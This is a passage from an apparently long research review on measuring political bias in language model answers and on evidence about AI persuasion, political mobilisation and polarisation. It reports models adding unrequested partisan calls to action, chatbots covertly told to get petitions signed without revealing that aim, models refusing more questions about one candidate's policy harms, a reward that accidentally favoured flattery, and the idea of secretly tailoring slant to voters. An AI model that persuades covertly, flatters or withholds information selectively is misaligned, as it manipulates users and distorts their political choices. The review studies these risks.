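In an appendix on 250 of the prompts, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer politely said only that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. In others, one side's answer was clearly more persuasive. The gap between the two graders was widest for Llama 4, so that model's low score depends partly on which model graded it.

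### Scoring three endings by hand

An annotator could judge the ending of an answer separately from its body. Suppose that the user has typed "Summarise the debate over a carbon tax", that the model's summary is accurate and balanced, and that the annotator has these instructions:

1. Mark any words that urge the reader to do something political.
2. If there are any, check whether the user asked for them.
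3. If the user did not, decide whether people on both sides could do what the words urge without working against their own view.

An answer scores 0 if it has no unrequested call to action, 1 if it has one that both sides can follow, and 2 if only one side can follow it.

The annotator marks the whole sentence "Call your representative today and demand action". The score is 2 because the user asked for a summary and only supporters of the tax can follow the instruction.

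"Vote" is also a call to action that the user didn't request, but people on either side can follow it, so it scores 1. It would score 2 if it came after a paragraph that favored one side.

The third ending tells readers that a committee accepts written comments until Friday, "for or against". It doesn't urge them to do anything, so it scores 0. Some annotators will disagree, since Siskou and colleagues counted election dates as calls to action in campaign posts. The instructions therefore need an example of practical information that doesn't count.

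The table compares these scores with those a reasonable annotator might give on the two published scales, treating 5 on the second scale as fully neutral.

| Ending | Political lean, −3 to +3 | Neutrality, 1 to 5 | Call to action, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Call your representative today and demand action" | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| "Vote" | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Committee accepts comments "for or against" | 0 | 5 | 0 |

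On the two general scales, the balanced body reduces the partisan ending's effect on the ratings, and the "Vote" ending can't be distinguished from the informative one. The extra item distinguishes all three endings and shows a developer which words to remove.

OpenAI's five measures would probably catch "demand action" after a charged prompt. If the user had written "Why is Congress still sitting on its hands over carbon?", that ending would count as escalation because it amplifies the user's stance. The neutral request has no stance to amplify. The coverage is balanced, and the model has not refused or dismissed anybody's view. The only remaining measure is personal political expression, and graders could disagree about whether telling the reader to demand action expresses the model's own opinion. Only about 100 of OpenAI's prompts are neutral, so a model that added such a line to 2% of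 its neutral answers would do so about twice in the whole test, with little effect on its average.

A model can add unrequested calls to action to both sides and still pass Anthropic's test. Suppose one prompt asks for the evidence in favour of a carbon tax and its partner asks for the evidence against. If the first answer ends with "demand action" and the second with "tell your representative to keep energy affordable", the pair is even-handed, although neither user asked for a call to action. A partisan call at the end of a neutral summary could therefore escape both tests, and a simple call to "Vote" almost certainly would.

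### Why people disagree about the same answer

Some disagreement among raters comes from vague instructions, and better examples can reduce it. Solaiman and Dennison warned that even with a written guide, judging whether an answer matches a position is "highly subjective". Raters who fully understand the instructions can still disagree because they hold different political views.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match their own views. PARETO, the study of approval on both sides of 20 American disputes, found the same for political answers. A supporter of the carbon tax may read "demand action" as a natural conclusion, while an opponent immediately notices the call to action.

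The make-up of a small panel can then determine the score. Suppose two thirds of the available raters favour the tax, and a developer picks three at random for each answer. Supporters will be in the majority on about 74% of panels, so if they overlook the ending and the majority decides, about the same share of such answers will pass. Larger panels from the same pool make this worse, because they have a supporting majority more often.

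PALMS used three raters per answer and reported their gender, race and age, but not their politics. Recording which side each rater is on would be an easy improvement. An average of 3 out of 5 can mean that everyone found an answer mediocre, or that supporters gave it 5 and an equal number of opponents gave it 1. Only the second is a sign of partisanship, and a developer who keeps only the average can't tell which happened.

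### How far to trust a grading model

A grading model is fast and cheap, and it applies its instructions more consistently than a group of people does. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), which compares human and model labels of political bias in news, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 tracked the average human rating better than the median human annotator did. It also cites findings that models' output often reflects a uniform bias, such as a left-leaning one. A grader can be close to the average person on most texts and still err in the same direction whenever it errs.

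*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, compared two grading models with two people on 50 pairs of answers. The people agreed well with each other (kappa 0.75). Claude agreed with them less, at about 0.50, and GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, at about 0.33. Much of the gap came from pairs the researchers had chosen because they produced the most disagreement. On the other half, which the researchers sampled evenly, Claude's agreement with the people was 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the two people.

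The two graders in *Poli-Bias* were much better at comparing whole models than at scoring single answers. GLM-4.7 consistently gave higher bias scores than Claude, but they ranked the models in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.93), and their scores supported the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Errors on single answers partly cancel out when hundreds of scores are averaged. This is reassuring for published rankings, but less so for training, where a developer rewards individual answers and each mistaken score can reinforce the wrong one.

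Balanced answers may be the hardest to grade. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three models label answers as against, neutral or for a position, and each pair of graders agreed on 61% to 72% of the labels. Agreement was higher on answers from the seven models with downloadable weights than on those from the three closed models, where the published totals imply that two of the grader pairs agreed only about 51% and 40% of the time. The closed models also changed sides least often in response to a user's wording. If their answers were more balanced, many would have fallen near the line between neutral and one side, where a single sentence, such as a partisan ending to a fair summary, can change the label.

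Graders can also agree closely and still share an error. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three graders from across the political range of the models its researchers had tried: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre. The three agreed very closely, with kappas between 0.84 and 0.91. They then scored three control answers on a scale where positive numbers meant left-leaning text. The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5, which is on the left-leaning side of zero.

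There was only one balanced answer, and it may have leaned slightly left without the researchers noticing. But if the graders do score balanced text as mildly left-wing, a developer who trained a model until it scored zero would push it to the right of balanced. Comparing the graders' scores with those of people on both the left and the right would reveal this problem, while adding a fourth grader with the same tendency would not.

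In *Clash of Languages*, three graders marked the same 2,419 pairs of supporting and opposing passages. Gemini was slightly harder on its own passages than the other graders were, by 0.45 percentage points, so this comparison gave no sign that it favoured its own writing. The graders disagreed more about refusals. Gemini's and OpenAI's refusal scores correlated at 0.73, but Cohere's correlated negatively with both, meaning that Cohere's model tended to give lower refusal scores to answers that the other two scored higher. A developer who used only Cohere's model could draw the wrong conclusion about which models refuse.

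### Rewards built from written principles

When a rater only picks the better of two answers, nobody can tell afterwards whether a warm tone, a fair summary or a rousing last line decided it. Gaebler and colleagues tried to make the reasons visible. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separate items, each with a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. A model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

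$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k(x,y)$ is the score on item $k$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is the item's weight. The researchers set the starting weights by having a model rank sample answers using the constitution, then finding the weights that best reproduced its rankings.

An early version had a single item for political balance, on which an answer that argued both sides well would get the same mark as one that argued neither. The researchers replaced it with two items, one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for how fully it develops right-leaning arguments. An answer that argues neither side, which GPT-5 sometimes passed when grading Anthropic's test, scores low on both.

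The researchers then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. For each training question, they trained the model on the candidate answer with the highest reward. All three models they tried (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) moved to the right as the change grew, including on political topics left out of training. The change makes the rewards of one-sided answers rise or fall, but it doesn't affect the reward of an answer that develops both sides equally, because the gain and the loss cancel out.

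The researchers could therefore adjust a model's political lean by degrees, but their method doesn't establish how far a developer should adjust it. They measured lean by having another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judge whether liberal or conservative Americans would like an answer more, so their neutral point is only as good as that model's judgement. Raising the reward for helpfulness also made some models more liberal, so the control over lean was not entirely separate from helpfulness.

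Because the weights were visible, Gaebler and colleagues could also see that those fitted to Gemma's rankings mistakenly gave a slight reward for flattery, which Claude's constitution discourages. A developer using an ordinary reward model would have had no simple way to see this. The researchers changed the weight to a penalty, and the trained models' ratings of a poem or a mathematical solution then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The improvement carried over to written arguments, which were not in the training data.

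The items do not control behaviour that none of them describes, and training may even encourage such behaviour if it tends to accompany something that raises the reward. If the only relevant items measure how fully an answer argues each side, the carbon tax summary gets the same reward whether it ends with "demand action", "Vote" or the committee's deadline. A developer would have to add an item for unrequested calls to action.

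The item could still be dropped if it rarely applied. To save money, the researchers used only 89 of the 329 items. They kept those whose scores varied at least as much as a yes-or-no item that applies to 10% of answers, plus any they wanted to adjust. That threshold is about 0.47 bits of entropy, a measure of variation. A yes-or-no item that applied to 3% of answers would have only 0.19 bits, so a developer would have to choose to keep it.

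Their method for detecting flattery would also work well for calls to action. The grader obtains a second answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, then compares the two. If "Why is Congress still sitting on its hands over carbon? Summarise the debate" produces "demand action" and the plain request does not, the user's opinion probably prompted the phrase. If both versions produce it, the phrase comes from the model's training, and the developer should check the example answers and ratings used.

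## Effects on persuasion, political action and polarisation

Someone who reads "demand action" at the end of a carbon tax summary might come to favour the tax, plan to call her representative, actually call, or think worse of people who oppose the tax. A change in one of these outcomes is weak evidence of a change in another. For example, a newly persuaded reader may never call, while existing supporters can do so without any change of opinion. Most experiments with language models have measured opinion.

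### Opinions on policies

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short text is enough to change opinions. In November and December 2022, 4,829 Americans read either a persuasive message of about 200 words from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, or a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. They rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The persuasive messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. Across four other policies, including a carbon tax, the average gain was 3.2 points. Messages written by ordinary people were about as persuasive on smoking and guns. The models are obsolete, but reading one message resembles reading a summary more closely than a long conversation with a chatbot does.

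Conversations with newer models seem to have larger effects. Chen and colleagues, who found GPT-5 making calls to action that nobody had specified, ran two experiments in August and November 2025 with 19,145 people. In August, four chatbots argued for lower college tuition for immigrants without legal status, and support rose by an average of 20 percentage points compared with a placebo group. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the video's was 5.9. The 5.9-point figure comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples, because the researchers' own video failed to play.

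Better models are a plausible reason for the change. The chatbots had more time to persuade participants, who typically read about 600 words from them, but the chatbot in the older experiment had a similar advantage. That experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) by much of the same team, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet no more persuasive than campaign videos.

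In November, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The "plain" prompt told it only to persuade, while the "information" prompt told it to rely on facts and evidence. The table shows how far participants moved towards the chatbot's side, in percentage points.

| Model | Overall | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
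| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 with the plain prompt had the largest effect and scored exceptionally high on calls to action. Across all conversations, calls to action were more strongly linked to opinion change than the other nine strategies Chen and colleagues rated. Each extra point on the five-point call-to-action rating went with a shift of about 0.38 points on the five-point opinion scale. This held when the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and prompt.

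A chatbot may suggest calling a state representative because the participant has just started to agree, so the call to action may follow the change of opinion rather than cause it. Chen and colleagues warn about this and say that finding out whether calls to action persuade people would require assigning strategies at random.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues found, which are an average of how far everyone moved along a long scale. Chen and colleagues counted how many people switched between supporting a policy and not supporting it, and someone near the middle can switch after only a small change in opinion.

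Both teams also measured opinion straight after a single session. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion over a longer period and, as the title states, found little effect. The study enrolled 4,423 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota on a chat platform in the summer of 2026, and paid them for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited signed up, so the volunteers may be unusual. Still, the study is closer to everyday chatbot use than a survey in which the whole conversation is about one policy, which is a good reason not to treat 20 points as a forecast.

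### Voting intentions

A model can sway voters without being instructed to persuade them. The main evidence comes from *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), a study of 935 registered voters conducted during the 2024 presidential campaign, when Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee. In five exchanges, 695 of the voters discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, while the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts. Before and after, each person divided 100 points between Biden and Donald Trump to show which way they leaned.

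Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 among people who talked to a model. The gain over the control group was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. His share rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among neutral participants, and stayed at about 93 among Biden supporters. All three models' replies favoured Biden, whichever candidate the participant supported.

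The figure usually quoted is larger, with Biden's lead in a simulated vote growing from 0.7% to 4.6%. That calculation counts even a slight lean as a full vote, so a neutral participant who moves from 50 to 51 adds a whole vote to Biden's lead. About a quarter of the neutral participants moved towards Biden. A slight lean months before an election is a real change in stated intention, but it does not show that the person will vote that way.

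Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate persuasion in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. More than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, then chatted for about six minutes with a model that argued for one of them. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this kind of shift was "not a huge effect". Many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

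Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes much larger shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters "in many cases". That article covers two papers and experiments in four countries, so its figure shouldn't replace the American result.

Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. Someone who asks for a summary has no such warning. She might be less guarded, but she might also be less attentive to politics than a paid participant, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

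### Signing, donating and voting

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on political action. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions, such as ones to protect trees or make seats in parliament proportional to votes. The models had instructions not to reveal that aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered a name and email address on a petition website and submitted the form.

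The conversations raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave an average of 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading people:

| Strategy | Extra signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any mix of the strategies, at the model's choice | 23.7 |
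| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Moving from shared values to a pledge, step by step | 20.6 |
| Facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

The four strategies left out of the table fell between the lowest and highest figures. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective way to get people to sign, although it had been the most effective way to change opinions. The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. But the two effects also appeared in different groups, with opinions changing mainly among people who had not supported the petition and the extra signatures coming mainly from people who already had.

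If "demand action" in the carbon tax summary works the same way, it could lead existing supporters to make more calls without changing anyone's opinion, and a developer who tested only for persuasion would miss this effect.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also measured donations. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. This shows that AI can persuade people to do something that costs them money, but giving to a children's charity is less divisive than lobbying for a tax.

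None of these experiments measured whether anyone voted, and none varied only the call to action. In the petition study, every persuasive conversation aimed at a signature, so its results combine the effect of the request with that of several minutes of argument, encouragement and planning. Participants were also taking a paid survey with the petition one click away. Phoning a representative takes more effort than signing, and a single sentence at the end of a summary is a much weaker push than a seven-minute conversation.

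The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give everyone the same balanced carbon tax summary, assign the last sentence at random, and count how many people then use a real form to contact their representative. If 5% would do so without a call to action and "demand action" raised this to 7%, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 2,200 readers for each ending, well within the size of the studies above. The form would have to accept messages both for and against the tax, so that the count included opponents whom the ending had provoked.

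### Stray's case against banning persuasion

Stray argues against responding to these results by training a model never to change anyone's mind. If a developer measured how far each version of a model shifted voting intentions and trained it to reduce that shift to zero, the training would penalise good and bad reasons for changing one's mind equally. When a user came across a strong argument against her own view, the model would score best by arguing against it, hiding crucial information or lying. Stray compares this to a known problem in robotics, where a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings can learn to stop people from changing them too.

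Stray concludes that better facts and arguments should persuade people, and that what matters is how they came to change their minds. On this view, the shift towards Biden in 2024 doesn't by itself prove bias, but a separate test of 18 models gives some reason for suspicion. Potter and colleagues found that the models refused 36% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies but only 17% of those about Trump's. If the models withheld similar information in the conversations, some voters shifted without hearing the full case.

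The argument justifies keeping reasons and evidence, but not "Call your representative today and demand action". Without that sentence, the summary still contains every fact and argument that might persuade a reader to support the tax, and she can still decide to call.

Some calls to action contain reasons. Readers of "The committee votes on Friday and two members are undecided, so call today" learn when a call would count and why. A model can keep both facts and drop the instruction, and the facts are then equally useful to opponents. A good argument for the tax is also an argument for acting on it, but only for readers it convinces, and a model writing one ending for everybody cannot tell which readers those are.

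Stray's warning applies to how developers enforce a rule on calls to action. Training a model so that its readers never take political action would reward it for hiding registration deadlines and polling station addresses. A rule against unrequested calls to action avoids this because it penalises certain wording regardless of what readers do.

It is less clear how much AI persuasion relies on the kind of reasons Stray wants to protect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. So AI's advantage probably comes from how much material it produces, and a reader who gets ten claims in a minute can hardly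 weigh them all. GPT-5 also became much less persuasive when Chen and colleagues told it to rely on evidence.

Some of the claims are also false. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when told to be truthful. Stray's argument does not justify false claims, however persuasive they are.

### Feelings towards the other side

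Supporters of balanced answers often hope these answers will reduce affective polarisation, the dislike and distrust between political camps. PARETO showed that both sides tend to approve of such answers, but people can approve of an answer and still dislike their opponents. The experiments that measured feelings mostly used chatbots that spoke for one party, and none gave people a balanced summary.

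*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. In one, 500 people spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about environmental policy while it played a typical member of the other party. Their warmth towards that party rose by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. That study had no control group, but others did. In a later one with 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with a "Republican" chatbot raised warmth by nearly 10 points more than a chat about cats and dogs. A week later the difference was 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance. Pooled data from two studies did show a faint effect after a week, mostly among the most extreme partisans.

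The chatbot also had some effect on behaviour. After talking to it about immigration, 67% of participants chose a real three-minute conversation with someone from the other party over three minutes of reflecting on their own death, compared with 61% in the control group. Participants made the choice immediately after the chat, so the result does not show how long the willingness lasts.

The chatbots seem to have worked mainly by correcting mistakes about the other party. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly consumption, when the average Republican moderately supported it. The "Republican" chatbot was less favourable to such consumption than real Republicans are, but it was still closer to their actual view than the Democrats' guess. Ratings of the conversations also showed that these chatbots differed from the control chatbots more in challenging stereotypes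 than in friendliness. A balanced carbon tax summary might have a similar effect if it told readers something surprising and true about the other side, for example that many opponents of the tax want lower emissions, but two paragraphs of familiar arguments would be less likely to do so.

To separate the effects of party and opinion, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, randomly assigned 1,983 Americans to chat with a bot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. The researchers measured affective polarisation as the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points before the chat.

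An other-party bot that agreed with participants narrowed the gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 5.3 points, compared with a same-party bot that agreed. It did this mostly by making people warmer towards the other party. On the same comparison, a same-party bot that disagreed narrowed the gap by 3.1 points, mainly by making people cooler towards their own party. Both changes reduce polarisation, but most people hope for the first kind. Participants' opinions on the issue did not measurably change, so feelings between parties can improve without persuasion on the issue.

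Of the four conditions, chatting with an other-party bot that disagreed is the most like reading the opposing case in a balanced answer. It narrowed the gap by 3 points, but the effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the bot's position. None of the effects on warmth remained after at least four weeks, and the small gains in the gun control chats had also faded by the three-month follow-up.

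*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examines what people write online, and links the arrival of ChatGPT to political posts with more polarised positions but less hostility. Politer posts may make politics more pleasant, but they could also come from people whose feelings have not changed and who used a model to write them.

On this evidence, a developer can reasonably hope that describing opponents fairly will briefly improve feelings toward them. Nobody has shown that a single answer, balanced or not, improves those feelings for long. Repeated contact might work better, but Lira Luttges and colleagues leave that question open.

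### When balance misleads

Balanced answers could leave readers with a false picture even if they did make people friendlier. Giving both sides equal space suits the question of whether a carbon tax is worth its cost, but not the settled question of whether humans are warming the climate.

The harder cases lie in between. Suppose that 18 of 20 good studies found that a carbon tax had cut emissions and two found no effect. Giving each side a paragraph of equal length would give each dissenting study nine times the space of each of the others. A model could instead give the count and say what was unusual about the two dissenting studies. Opponents of the tax might find this slanted, and a rule that rewards equal approval from both sides would then push the model back towards equal paragraphs.

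Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* gives a more painful example. Stray had used a Llama model to write three kinds of answer to "Is the war in Gaza a genocide?" One took a firm position, one stressed complexity, and one set out the arguments on both sides. Maximum equal approval favours the last. The article's author, Lena Slachmuijlder, asks whether a model should present all viewpoints on such a question as equally valid. She suggests multi-partiality, a peacebuilding principle that means engaging fairly with every side without treating them all as morally equivalent.

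That principle is attractive, but somebody still has to decide which side comes off worse. A more modest approach is for the model to separate the parts of the question, explaining how each side applies the legal definition of genocide and stating plainly what investigators have established about deaths and destruction. Omitting those facts or ending with a slogan would not make the answer more neutral.

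Staying balanced on contested value questions while being direct about facts also has a practical benefit. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) measured how far people agreed with misconceptions and found that LLMs were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. A model that ends its summaries with "demand action" may therefore lose the trust of the readers who most need to hear that the climate is warming.

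### Models that serve one camp

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible and would accept models that lean in different directions if users can choose among them. Some users would like this, including one participant in the study by Potter and colleagues who suggested trying an AI that isn't neutral because it would be "fun to converse with a right or left leaning AI".

The case for openly partisan models is mostly about honesty. A reader who chooses a party's chatbot knows that "demand action" is there to promote the party's cause, but a reader who discovers the same leaning in a supposedly neutral chatbot may feel cheated. In the 2024 experiment, Trump supporters whose support held firm or grew came away with a less favourable view of AI, and some complained about its bias. If people discount what a biased source tells them, an honest label also gives them some protection.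 Partisan models would also help small campaigns that cannot afford speechwriters.

The protection is limited, because people in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the model was trying to persuade them and their views still shifted. A label also does nothing for people who already agree, whom Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found easiest to move to action. A partisan model with millions of loyal users could therefore be a powerful way to mobilise them, even if it never converted an opponent. Parties have always tried to mobilise their supporters, so this is not wrong in itself. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues worry that political contests could come to depend on who has access to the most capable AI rather than on who has the better case.

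The other worry is that separate models would drive the camps further apart. A chatbot that shares its user's party and always agrees would rarely correct a false belief about the other side. Kim and colleagues found more affective polarisation after conversations with such a bot than after conversations that challenged people's expectations. But the study had no control group that didn't use a bot, so the agreeable bot may have left people as hostile as they were before. Participants also found the challenging conversations less satisfying. If that holds outside the experiment, people who can choose between models will tend to choose the one that agrees with them.

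Secretly tailoring a model's political slant to each voter looks worse than using an openly partisan model or a single neutral one. Potter and colleagues estimated what would have happened if Biden supporters and neutral voters had talked only to Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three models, and Trump supporters only to GPT-4, the least pro-Biden. The simulated margin would have moved from a Trump lead of 0.4% to a Biden lead of 6.8%. The estimate rests on small subgroups, but it suggests that a campaign could gain more by matching the strength of the slant to each voter than by making the same strong appeal to everyone.

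The case for an openly stated political lean is much weaker for a general assistant that people also use for homework and medical questions. Its users did not choose it for its politics, and many would have no reason to look for a label disclosing its lean.
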